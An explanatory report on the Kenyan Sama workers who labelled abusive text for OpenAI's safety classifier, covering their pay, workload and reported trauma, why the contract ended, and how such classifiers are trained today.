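# TIME's 2023 Report on Kenyan Workers Who Labelled Toxic Text for OpenAI

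## What TIME reported and how the OpenAI contract ended

On 18 January 2023, TIME published an investigation into a small group of workers in Nairobi, Kenya, who had read and tagged descriptions of sexual abuse, hate and violence for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI needed the tags to train software to recognise such text. The workers were employed by Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that they took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, that the four he interviewed said the reading had scarred them mentally, and that Sama had abandoned the project in February 2022, eight months early.

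The project began in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI had GPT-3, a language model trained on hundreds of billions of words of internet text. It wrote fluently, but it was also prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks because parts of the internet are full of them, and that made it hard to sell. Perrigo writes that hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean the training text by hand. OpenAI instead set out to build a safety classifier, a model that scores text for categories such as sexual content, hate or violence. Developers can use one to remove the worst text from training data, or to catch harmful text in a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

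A classifier of this kind learns from examples that people have read or viewed and then tagged. This tagging is called data labelling. Content moderation is a different job, though it can involve similar material. A moderator decides whether a user's post on a live platform breaks the platform's rules and should come down. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a Sama moderator who went through hundreds of Facebook photos and videos a day, with about a minute for each. Sama did both kinds of work in Nairobi, for different clients, and some later coverage does not distinguish between them. People also help to train chatbots by rating their answers, but the job Perrigo describes at Sama was tagging text for a detector.

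Sama called itself an "ethical AI" company. It had started as a non-profit, Samasource, and took its present name in early 2021 as part of its change into a business. Google, Microsoft and Walmart bought data labelling from it. Its executives liked to say that the best way to help poor countries was to "give work, not aid", and it claimed to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. These claims had some outside support. In its own defence, Sama (2022) pointed to its certification as a B Corporation, a private label for firms that meet certain social standards, and to a randomised study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people whom Sama had trained and put in its hiring pool earned more than a control group. The study is evidence that a place at Sama was better than the alternatives in Nairobi, but it has little to do with how months of reading about child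 abuse affect a person.

The reputation was worth money. It helped Sama to raise $70 million from investors, according to Foxglove's *Sama’s response to TIME’s exposé on Facebook moderators* (2022); Foxglove is a legal non-profit in London that was preparing a case against the company, so hardly a neutral party. It also brought in OpenAI, which told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, for TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, that Sama's "commitment to good practices" was one reason for hiring it. (The company is now liquidating, and blames lawsuits, as Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported.)

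Billy Perrigo, a TIME correspondent in London, wrote about Sama's moderation work for Facebook in February 2022. He told the Columbia Journalism Review (*Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, 2023) that he learned only afterward that OpenAI had also been a Sama client. He was still reporting that story when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave a story about an obscure contract much wider interest.

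TIME's reporter had hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. All four asked for anonymity because they feared for their livelihoods. Both companies sent him statements. This material is good evidence for sums, dates and what the two companies had agreed, but interviews with four of about three dozen workers are weaker evidence for how the work affected the group as a whole. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's employees in Kenya had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, that it later built the tool into ChatGPT, and that the work also helped it remove toxic text from training data.

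### Three contracts and three teams

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and in November it began sending Sama text, eventually tens of thousands of snippets. Sama split around three dozen workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were junior labellers, called agents, and more senior quality analysts checked their tags.

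The number of workers is uncertain. *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, an August 2023 Guardian article about workers who had petitioned Kenya's parliament, put the number on Sama's OpenAI account at 51, more than Perrigo reported. The petitioners said that some of the material was images, so the Guardian's figure may include people outside Perrigo's three text teams, or people who joined and left at different times. Neither source explains the difference.

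OpenAI never paid the full $200,000 because the work stopped early. It said the contracts were worth about $150,000 over the whole partnership. At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, which was not the workers' wage, that comes to 12,000 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work for each of three dozen people. The project lasted from November to March, so either the teams were not always at full strength or Sama did not bill for every hour they worked. The job was small compared with Sama's contract to moderate content for Facebook, which was worth $3.9 million in 2022 alone, around twenty times the face value of the OpenAI contracts.

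OpenAI does not name its outsourcers, so it is unknown whether other firms labelled the same kind of text for it. In August 2023, Perrigo still knew only of Sama doing this work.

### The image pilot

In February 2022 Sama took on a pilot project for OpenAI, separate from the text contracts, to collect and deliver sexual and violent images. OpenAI told Perrigo that labelling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer, but did not otherwise explain what it wanted the images for. OpenAI also builds image generators, and the pilot appears to have been unrelated to ChatGPT.

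According to a billing document that Perrigo saw, Sama delivered a sample batch of 1,400 images that month and OpenAI paid $787.50 for it, about 56 cents an image. The document listed some images under C4, OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse, and others under codes for sexual violence and for graphic injury or death. Some of the images were illegal under United States law.

Sama said its agreement with OpenAI did not mention illegal content, but that after work had started, OpenAI sent "additional instructions" that referred to "some illegal categories". According to Sama, staff in East Africa objected, and the company stopped the pilot at once and gave notice that it would cancel all its other work for OpenAI. It also said that the employees dealing with the client had not put the request through the proper checks, and that it had dismissed people over this and tightened its vetting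 of sales.

OpenAI called the affair a miscommunication. It said that it had never intended anyone to collect C4 material, that its filters did not need any, and that it told Sama so as soon as Sama raised the issue. In one statement to Perrigo, OpenAI confirmed receiving 1,400 images that included the C4 category. In a second, it said that it had not opened or viewed the content and so could not confirm whether it included any C4 images. Both statements can be true if the delivery came with the category codes, because OpenAI would then have known what the files were supposed to contain without looking at them.

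The two companies' dispute over who asked for what remains unresolved. In the two statements Perrigo quotes, OpenAI does not deny that it sent further instructions. The instructions would probably settle the question, but Perrigo does not reproduce them. The existence of a code for child abuse images proves little either way, because a company needs a name for such material whether it wants to collect it or keep it out of its systems.

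### Why Sama left

Four Sama employees told Perrigo that their managers had given them a different reason, saying the company was leaving because of TIME.

They meant his first investigation, *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022), published on 14 February 2022. It described an office in Nairobi where nearly 200 people from across the continent screened Facebook posts for all of Sub-Saharan Africa. They watched footage of killings and abuse, with a target of about 50 seconds for each decision, and some took home around $1.50 an hour. In the summer of 2019, a group of them threatened to strike over pay and conditions. Sama flew in two executives from San Francisco and within weeks fired the group's leader, Daniel Motaung, a young South African graduate who was drawing up the papers for a trade union. Perrigo based this account on more than a dozen interviews with current and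 former staff, and on company emails, payslips and contracts. Sama denied that any strike or labour action had taken place. It said that it had dismissed three employees for breaking workplace rules and that it paid its moderators three times the Kenyan minimum wage.

The story was a serious problem for Sama, which marketed itself as an ethical company. Internal messages that Perrigo later obtained show executives in San Francisco scrambling to contain the damage. A Lufthansa subsidiary wanted its name removed from Sama's website and later ended its business with the company. Towards the end of that week, Sama published a rebuttal, which Foxglove mocked for denying almost nothing. *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise* (Perrigo, 2022) reported that at the start of March Sama promised its Facebook moderators a raise of between 30% and 50%. Sama's chief executive, Wendy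 Gonzalez, had already written to a group of senior executives on 17 February, three days after the story appeared: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work."

Her message shows that she had made the decision by 17 February, but the sentence doesn't include a reason. No published source gives the date when staff in Nairobi objected to the image request, and the billing document dates the delivery only to February. If the objection came in the first days of the month, Sama may already have been preparing to leave the contract before TIME published its story. If it came after the story appeared on the 14th, even the people involved would find it hard to separate the two causes.

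Sama cancelled its text contracts as well as the image work, which counts somewhat against its version. A request for illegal images is reason enough to stop collecting images, but a weaker reason to give up three text contracts that had been running since November with no reported request for anything unlawful. A supplier might well drop all its work for a client it no longer trusts, and Sama says it did this. But Sama was also in the middle of a scandal about traumatised workers, which gave it a second motive to end a project on which people read about abuse all day.

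There is also something odd about the idea that bad press did it alone. TIME had written about Facebook, and hardly anyone outside the two companies knew about OpenAI. Yet Sama kept the Facebook contract for another year and dropped the one nobody had heard of. The obvious reply is that the Facebook contract was worth far more, and that the OpenAI work was cheap to give up and would make an ugly second headline if it came out. (It did come out, and it did.)

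The four employees are less reliable on why the contract ended than on their own working lives, because they can only report what managers told them. The managers may have been guessing, or may have blamed TIME because it was convenient. Perrigo had written the story that may have led Sama to end the contract. He presents both explanations without choosing between them, but near the top of the same article he writes that the traumatic nature of the work led Sama to cancel, which is a third version.

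Later statements have not cleared this up. In the interview for TheWrap, published in May 2023, OpenAI said that it had asked Sama for more information about working conditions, and that Sama had then announced it was leaving content moderation. There is no mention of images in this account, and it is undated, so it could describe events in February 2022 or months later. Gonzalez stood by the image explanation when the BBC interviewed her in August 2023. "We wrapped up this work immediately," she said, according to the version published by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. That may well be true of the pilot, but the text labelling went on into March.

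Most likely, the image request ended the pilot and the Facebook story made the rest of the business with OpenAI seem not worth keeping. The documents are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, and a dated record of the complaint from Nairobi could still change the conclusion.

### The workers, and Sama's retreat from moderation

In late February 2022, Sama's human resources staff called the labellers to a meeting and told them the OpenAI work was ending. One worker recalled being told that the company did not want to expose its people to such content again. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," the worker told Perrigo. Most of the group moved to other Sama projects, which paid less because they lacked the monthly bonus for explicit content, and the rest lost their jobs.

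Two of the workers later described the change to the Guardian, in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished. Alex Kairu went straight from the OpenAI project to labelling images of cars, and wished someone had asked him how he was. Richard Mathenge said that he and his colleagues felt they had lost their income while still dealing with serious trauma. Sama responded that it had given its employees full notice of its withdrawal. At least one labeller was still working in early March 2022, and wrote to OpenAI's researchers for guidance on an ambiguous passage. Sama delivered its last batch of labelled text that month. If Sama had not cancelled the contract, the work would have continued until about November.

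On 10 January 2023 Sama went further and announced that it would stop moderating content and doing natural language processing, the kind of text work it had done for OpenAI. From March it would concentrate on computer vision, labelling images and video for uses such as driver safety. In a statement to TIME, it blamed "the current economic climate". It planned to cut about 3% of its staff, around 200 people according to Context. Some of them were foreigners whose permission to stay in the region depended on their jobs, according to the Financial Times report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2023). Sama offered severance pay and a year of mental health support.

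Cori Crider of Foxglove disputed the economic explanation, saying Meta, Facebook's parent company, had ended the contract just as moderators were organising. Foxglove was supporting Motaung's lawsuit against Sama and Meta. Meta said only that it respected Sama's decision. Sama also told Perrigo that it had spent the past year moving clients off this kind of work. If so, it began withdrawing in early 2022, around the time of the Facebook story and the break with OpenAI, and was not suddenly responding to the economy. According to the Financial Times, Meta continued to use about 1,500 Sama workers for data labelling.

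TIME published its report on the OpenAI project eight days after this announcement and eleven months after Sama cancelled the project, so the report caused neither. Perrigo had been working on it since before ChatGPT came out, and Sama may have known by January that it was coming, but no source suggests that this influenced the decision Sama announced.

The two events were close enough together that some readers treated them as one. Quartz's *Open AI underpaid 200 Kenyans to perfect ChatGPT then sacked them* (2023) is a clear example. The 200 people in that headline were employed by Sama, not OpenAI, and Sama was laying them off as it left content moderation. The few dozen who had labelled text for OpenAI had been off the project since the previous spring.

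## How the labels trained a safety classifier, and whether people must still make them

In August 2022, five months after Sama's last delivery, OpenAI released *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes the whole process of building its safety classifier, including what went wrong. The paper doesn't name Sama or any other labelling firm, so readers can't tell from it what happened to the tags from Nairobi. The evidence for a connection is OpenAI's confirmation to TIME that Sama's workers had contributed to its detector, along with the matching purpose of the work. Sama's teams covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, which correspond to three of the paper's five main categories. The codes on Sama's bill for the image pilot don't strengthen the link. Like the paper's codes, they pair a letter with a number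 for severity, but they go up to V3 for violence, while the paper's categories for text stop at V2.

### From tagged text to a score

OpenAI began with a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of text it wanted to detect. The main categories are sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and the first three have levels of severity. For hate, the lowest level covers neutral mentions of a group and hateful remarks quoted for comment, both of which OpenAI counts as acceptable. Derogatory stereotypes come next, then threats and calls for violence. A labeller tagging a passage about sex therefore has to decide whether it is medical, erotic or criminal, which usually means reading it properly.

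Labellers use written instructions to decide which labels apply. Markov and colleagues found that when the instructions were vague, people relied on their own judgment, and the inconsistent labels impaired the model's training. OpenAI held regular sessions on cases where the outside labellers and its own auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions. The Sama labeller who wrote to OpenAI in March 2022 had this kind of problem. She asked whether a story in which consent became ambiguous counted as sexual violence, and the document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

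OpenAI built the small classifier from a GPT model already trained on a large body of text. It replaced the model's last layer with eight small networks, one for each main category and one for each of the three most severe subcategories. Training then adjusted the model so that its scores matched people's tags as closely as possible.

The tags are hard to check because most text is harmless, so a labeller who marked everything as safe would agree with an auditor nearly all the time. In each category, OpenAI's auditors looked at ten passages that labellers had tagged as harmful and ten that the model rated as probably harmful. OpenAI also split its data in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. Where the score conflicted with the tag, auditors checked a sample, and if more than 30% of the tags in it were wrong, people relabelled all the conflicting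 passages. OpenAI then retrained the model and went on to the next batch.

Whoever uses the finished classifier picks a cut-off score and removes any text that scores above it. A false alarm in a chat annoys one user, but one in the training data removes text that the new model would have learned from. Markov and colleagues warn that such classifiers raise too many false alarms on text about groups that are often the target of hate, so a strict filter could also remove harmless writing about those groups.

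This work differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies use to shape how a chatbot answers, though people often confuse the two. In that method, people compare several answers to the same prompt and choose the best. A second model learns to predict their choices, and companies then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. A safety classifier stays separate from the chatbot, and its labellers apply a written rule to passages that may have nothing to do with any chatbot. Rating is now a large business. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 contractors for the training-data company Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all of them worked on training language models, with tasks such as writing prompts or evaluating outputs.

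### Active learning and the share of harmful text

The worst text is rare in ordinary use. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so someone reading at random would need to read about 250,000 prompts to find a hundred examples. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. The model scores a large random sample of text from customers' use of OpenAI's products. People then label some passages drawn at random, some with high scores for a harmful category, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the model is least certain. OpenAI retrains the model on the new labels and repeats the process.

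Markov and colleagues compared active learning with purely random selection. Both methods started from 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round the model scored 500,000 passages, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. About 3.4% of the randomly chosen passages were harmful, compared with about 40% of those selected by active learning. Active learning also produced a better classifier in every category.

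Sama told TIME that its labellers had to read 70 passages in a nine-hour shift, while three workers said it was between 150 and 250. Applying OpenAI's two percentages to those numbers shows roughly how the selection method affects a working day.

| Passages in a shift | Harmful if chosen at random (3.4%) | Harmful if chosen by active learning (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | about 2 | 28 |
| 150 | about 5 | 60 |
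| 250 | about 9 | 100 |

This is an illustration, because the percentages come from customers' text and OpenAI may have chosen Sama's passages differently, for instance by searching particular websites. The true share could have been higher than 40%, since Perrigo writes that much of the text seemed to come from the darkest parts of the internet.

Active learning removes most of the harmless passages that labellers would otherwise read between harmful ones, without raising the number of harmful passages they read for each harmful example in the dataset. Suppose OpenAI wanted 1,000 harmful examples from people who each read 150 passages a shift. The labellers would need about 196 shifts with random selection and 17 with active learning. The client saves a great deal of money, but the labellers lose most of the passages that would have given them a rest. The audits have a similar effect, because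 auditors mostly look at passages that a person or the model has already marked as harmful.

An employer could put some of the harmless text back. If one passage in ten were harmful, the same 1,000 harmful examples would take about 67 shifts, and at the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, the extra 50 shifts would cost about $5,600. Concentrating the harmful text was therefore a choice, and avoiding it would have cost fairly little. Whether the same reading does less damage when it is spread out is a medical question.

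### Whether synthetic text could have replaced people in 2022

OpenAI was already using a language model, GPT-3, to write harmful examples. It gave GPT-3 templates that specified details such as the subject, the narrator and the type of text. This produced a first set of examples for categories that public datasets barely covered, such as self-harm, and OpenAI later generated more for the rarest subcategories. But people still had to read and label what GPT-3 wrote.

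OpenAI also tried doing without the labellers. It used GPT-3 to generate twice as many examples as its labelled training set contained, and tagged an example as harmful if the instructions had asked for something harmful. Adding this noisy data made the classifier worse. A smaller, more careful set of 69,000 examples did help. OpenAI built it from templates that attached the same insult either to a group of people or to an object such as a blanket, so that the classifier would stop treating the mere name of a group as hateful.

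Markov and colleagues measured the gains using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are harmful, and recall is the share of all harmful passages that the classifier flags. Lowering the cut-off score for flagging catches more harmful text but usually brings more false alarms. The curve plots precision against recall at every cut-off, and the area under it is a single number with a maximum of 1. A classifier that guessed at random would score close to zero on a rare category.

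The carefully made synthetic set raised the score for hate from .417 to .551, but the score for self-harm rose only from .063 to .086, which is close to useless. After OpenAI added 60,000 labelled passages from customers' real use, the scores rose to .843 for hate and .621 for self-harm. The score for violence rose much less, from .532 to .640.

These scores are for the basic version of the classifier and slightly exaggerate the difference. With a training technique that helps a model apply what it learns from public text to customers' text, the self-harm score was already .296 before OpenAI added the 60,000 passages, and .632 afterwards. Better engineering could close part of the gap, but well under half of it.

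The experiment doesn't establish that human judgment made the difference, because it changed two things at once. People had labelled the 60,000 passages, and the passages also came from the same kind of text as the test. A synthetic passage unlike anything a customer would write is a poor example, however accurate its label is. In 2022 the distinction between human labels and realistic text hardly mattered in practice, because OpenAI had no model that could label real text reliably enough to replace people. So it needed people, and synthetic text alone would have given it a much weaker tool.

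The results don't measure the value of Sama's labels in particular. Sama's workers seem to have tagged text from the web, and in the experiment labelled web text is part of the starting set of about 90,000 public examples, which OpenAI had before it added customer data.

### Models that write and apply the labels

OpenAI was promoting GPT-4 as a tool for content moderation by August 2023, and developers have since gone much further. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, trained on text written by models. Anthropic's staff write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. A model without the usual safety training then writes examples of both kinds of requests and answers. Other steps translate and paraphrase these examples or turn them into attacks,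 and another model removes cases where the first model refused to cooperate.

The label comes from the rule that prompted the text, much as in OpenAI's failed experiment of 2022. The method probably works now because the models that write the examples are far better and other models clean up their output. But Anthropic tested its classifiers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The line between a school chemistry lesson and a weapon recipe is easier to write down than the line between a hateful remark and a bitter joke. The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), still used synthetic training data and flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a trial.

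*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from a small company, Astroware AI, and an Indian university, is closer to what Sama's teams did. Its categories include sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Models wrote most of its roughly 1.26 million records. For each narrow type of harmful request, the developers also generated harmless requests on the same subject in much the same vocabulary, so that the classifier has to learn intent instead of keywords. On the test set that OpenAI published with its 2022 paper, the larger version scored 87.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall at one cut-off. The best of the other open classifiers in the comparison scored 81.0. Several of those had learned from text that people collected and annotated, so model-written examples are no longer clearly worse than human-annotated ones for training, even for abuse and hate.

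People are still part of the process. To make its synthetic requests sound real, *HaloGuard 1.0* modelled them on prompts from older datasets, some of which had human labels. It also reports that many of the classifier's apparent errors were mistakes in the tests' labels, and somebody has to decide in such cases whether the classifier or the label is right.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that reads a written policy together with the text it has to judge, and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. Developers can change the rules by editing the policy, without needing thousands of new examples. In March 2026 OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). But it trained the internal model behind this approach by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts.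 It also reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples, roughly the number of passages it had sent to Sama, could still do better on complex risks.

A developer can now build a good classifier for the subjects that Sama's teams covered without paying people to tag a large collection of abusive text. The developer still needs people to write the rules, settle borderline cases and label the test passages, but they have much less to read. For example, OpenAI evaluated gpt-oss-safeguard on the 2022 test set, three years after people had labelled it.

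### People who still read and write it

Companies have not necessarily stopped using this labour, even though they could do without most of it. Some of the remaining human work is red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its first constitutional classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked in every case. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and tests of the later systems took another 1,700. These hours show that safety work still depends on people, but they are poor evidence of psychological harm, because the participants were volunteers seeking a prize and the subject was weapons.

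More direct evidence of harm comes from Nairobi. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who had spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for an AI data-labelling company. He described insomnia, post-traumatic stress and damage to his marriage, and is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care. He also had a second job in the evenings, writing intimate messages to strangers under invented personas, so it is hard to know how much of the harm came from the labelling. It is also unclear whether his labels went into a safety classifier or another product. Other recent accounts from Kenya concern a different job. The young man at the centre of Cockerell (2025), in *In Kenya’s slums, they’re doing our digital dirty work*, was a content moderator for social media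 companies.

On 17 January 2025, contract workers filed a class action in federal court in Northern California against Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, and two other firms, Smart Ecosystem and Outlier AI. According to Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*, they accuse the firms of negligence and of failing to disclose how disturbing the material would be. *Tasked with Troubling Content*, an article by Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, reports the workers' claim that they had to enter material about suicide, child abuse and violence into AI models and monitor the results, sometimes in conversations that lasted for hours as the model generated follow-up questions. They say that this caused post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety, and that they had too little warning and support.

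Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) reported on an earlier suit, in which a Scale contractor accused the company of giving workers too little time to write safe responses to questions about self-harm and violence. Scale has since agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle wage claims, and a court has given preliminary approval. The law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* treats the suit over disturbing prompts as separate, so the settlement is not a finding that the work injured anyone.

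If the allegations are true, both the work and its location have changed. Sama's labellers read existing passages, while the American contractors say they had to come up with disturbing material themselves and keep discussing it with a model. That is closer to red-teaming and chatbot training, so synthetic data for classifiers would not eliminate it.

### The argument about a hidden human cost

Critics argue that companies present safety as a technical achievement and keep quiet about the people harmed in the process. The Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes OpenAI, has written that the industry may be hiding its dependence on this labour, warning in a passage Perrigo quotes that "out of sight is also out of mind". OpenAI's 2022 paper partly supports this criticism. It thanks its "data workers", and a paragraph on their welfare says that counsellors vet them in advance, that they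 have access to mental health support and that they can leave the task at any time. But it attributes these arrangements to unnamed vendors and gives no figures for pay or daily workload, so readers in August 2022 could not check them. Perrigo's interviewees later described the support at Sama very differently.

OpenAI called the work a necessary step, and the case for it is serious. A labeller reads a passage once, and the classifier can then screen text for a vast number of users. It can also spare other people from reading such text, and Markov and colleagues write that they hope to make moderation "less demanding of human labor". If OpenAI had released a chatbot without such a filter, more people would probably have come across abusive text, many without having agreed to it.

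OpenAI's case that it needed human labels in 2022 is stronger than the case against it, and the company's own experiments support it. But that need doesn't explain why a few dozen people had to read so much of this text each shift, or what support they were given, and the workers complained about those conditions. The defence is also weaker now. A company that asks people to tag abusive text in bulk today has to explain why model-written examples and a small human-labelled test set would not be enough.

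## Pay, workload and psychological harm on the OpenAI project

### From the billing rate to take-home pay

OpenAI paid $12.50 for each hour of labelling, of which agents took home between $1.32 and $1.44 after tax. Three employees told Perrigo that an agent's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, about $170. Agents also got a monthly bonus of about $70 because the content was explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. Quality analysts could take home up to $2 an hour if they met all their targets.

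The hourly rate depends on how many shifts a month contains. Basic pay and the bonus total $240 a month, which is $1.33 an hour over twenty nine-hour shifts or $1.21 over twenty-two. Richard Mathenge, who led a team on the project, told Kantrowitz (2023), in *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*, that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour and sometimes less. He may have meant basic pay alone, which comes to 94 cents an hour over twenty shifts.

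Sama said that workers on the project could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range. Sama's lowest figure is only 14 cents above Perrigo's. Much of the difference between their highest figures may come from team leaders, whom Perrigo's figures don't cover.

| Take-home pay per hour | Amount | $12.50 divided by that amount |
|---|---|---|
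| Agent, minimum (Perrigo) | $1.32 | 9.5 |
| Agent who exceeded all targets (Perrigo) | $1.44 | 8.7 |
| Quality analyst, maximum (Perrigo) | $2.00 | 6.3 |
| Lowest figure from Sama | $1.46 | 8.6 |
| Highest figure from Sama | $3.74 | 3.3 |

The $12.50 had to cover more than one person's wage, so the ratio doesn't measure Sama's profit. Sama said the rate covered infrastructure and the salaries and benefits of the agents, their quality analysts and their team leaders. Take-home pay also leaves out tax and whatever the employer spends on pensions, health insurance and meals.

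To illustrate how much difference this could make, suppose ten agents work with two analysts and one leader, and the client pays only for the agents' hours. If each agent takes home $1.40 an hour, each analyst $2 and the leader $3.74, the team takes home about $22 of every $125 that Sama bills. Even if tax and benefits doubled the cost of employing them, about $82 would be left for offices, computers, managers, sales staff and profit. Sama has not published its costs, so its margin is unknown, but wages were almost certainly a small part of the price.

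OpenAI told Kantrowitz that it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour. It did pay Sama that rate for each hour of work, and CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* also cites documents with that figure. But if OpenAI thought the workers received that money, it had badly misunderstood its own contract.

### How much they read

Sama said workers labelled 70 passages a shift, while three workers told Perrigo the figure was 150 to 250. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on Mathenge's team, told the Guardian that he went through as many as 700 a day. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000.

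| Passages in a nine-hour shift | Average time for each | Total over 12,000 billed hours |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (Sama) | 7.7 minutes | 93,000 |
| 150 (workers, low end) | 3.6 minutes | 200,000 |
| 250 (workers, high end) | 2.2 minutes | 333,000 |
| 700 (Okinyi, maximum) | 46 seconds | 933,000 |

The last column offers a rough check. At 70 passages a shift, the teams would have read about 93,000, which fits the tens of thousands that OpenAI sent. At 150 to 250, each passage would have needed at least two readings on average, and probably more. This is possible because quality analysts reread agents' work and a client may want several people to tag the same text. Sama's number is therefore more plausible as an average over the whole project, but managers could have set much higher targets on particular days.

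Okinyi's figure of 700 passages in nine hours is hard to accept if he read typical passages in full. At an ordinary reading speed, that would be possible only if the passages averaged fewer than about 185 words. But his job was to check other people's tags, so he may have skimmed much of the text, and he gave 700 as a maximum.

Estimates of how much each person read also depend on the size of the workforce, which is uncertain. If the workers shared the 12,000 hours equally, each would have done about 37 shifts by Perrigo's count of three dozen workers, or about 26 by the Guardian's count of 51. At 70 to 250 passages per shift, each person would have read roughly 1,800 to 9,300 passages in a few months.

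### Counselling and OpenAI's responsibility

All four workers Perrigo interviewed were entitled to see "wellness" counsellors, but they said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called the claim that workers had only group sessions "incorrect" and said they could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time.

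The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can employ therapists and still set targets that leave workers no time to see them. But they contradict each other on whether workers were refused individual sessions. The workers' own accounts also vary. ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition* quotes their later petition to Kenya's parliament as saying that they had no psychosocial support throughout the contract. Mathenge, one of the petitioners, had told Kantrowitz that a counsellor did come "at some point" but seemed unqualified and asked basic questions, such as his name. The evidence is better for the weaker claim that support existed but was poor and hard to get.

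OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It told Perrigo that its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered individual counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit content, let them refuse any work without penalty, and gave sensitive material only to those with special training. The word "previous" suggests that by January 2023 OpenAI no longer believed all of this. OpenAI did not explain how it had formed this understanding or whether it had checked it.

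Sama employed the workers and ran the office, so OpenAI had a reasonable case for holding it mainly responsible. But OpenAI chose the text and agreed the price, and labellers took questions about difficult passages to its researchers. OpenAI also told ITWeb Africa that it sets its own "ethical and wellness standards" for the people who label its data, so it ought to know whether its supplier meets them.

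### What workers said the reading did to them

One of the four workers Perrigo interviewed described recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse he had read about, and called the experience "torture". Okinyi told Kantrowitz he had developed insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. His wife saw him change and left him in 2022. "It destroyed my mental health," he said, though he also felt good about ChatGPT's success. He told the Guardian he had started to avoid people. Mathenge watched his team become withdrawn and reluctant to come to work, though he too was proud of what they had done.

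Perrigo was slow to see how text could cause psychological harm. He told CJR that he had been used to interviewing Facebook moderators, who watch violent videos, and that the danger of video is easier to grasp. One of the OpenAI labellers told him that after weeks and months of daily reading, the material seeps into the brain and won't leave.

CBS News interviewed three former Sama workers, whom it described as having worked on projects for Meta and OpenAI. But the harms they described came mainly from images and video. Naftali Wambalo had sorted pornography and extreme violence from social media, and said it had damaged his marriage. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan had reviewed footage of war victims and found it easier to cry than to speak. Both are suing Sama and Meta over psychological harm. Their accounts are good evidence about Sama as an employer but weak evidence about the text project.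 Sama told CBS that "fully-licensed professionals" had provided counselling and that its pay was fair for the region. Wambalo said the workers had needed psychiatrists and psychologists.

Such testimony can establish that people became ill and that they blame the work. It is stronger evidence of the cause when the symptom matches the material. These workers' insomnia could also have come from the pandemic or their later loss of income, but a recurring image of a particular passage is much harder to attribute to anything except reading it. Interviews can't show how common the harm was, because the people who suffered most have the most reason to talk to a journalist, and nobody assessed the teams before they started or compared them with Sama employees who were labelling pictures of cars.

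### Medical evidence from Facebook moderators

In December 2024, lawyers for Sama's former Facebook moderators filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, in the moderators' case against Sama and Meta. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of the 185 claimants volunteered for assessment, and that Kanyanya classed 81% of them as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Meta declined to comment on the reports because of the litigation, and Sama did not respond.

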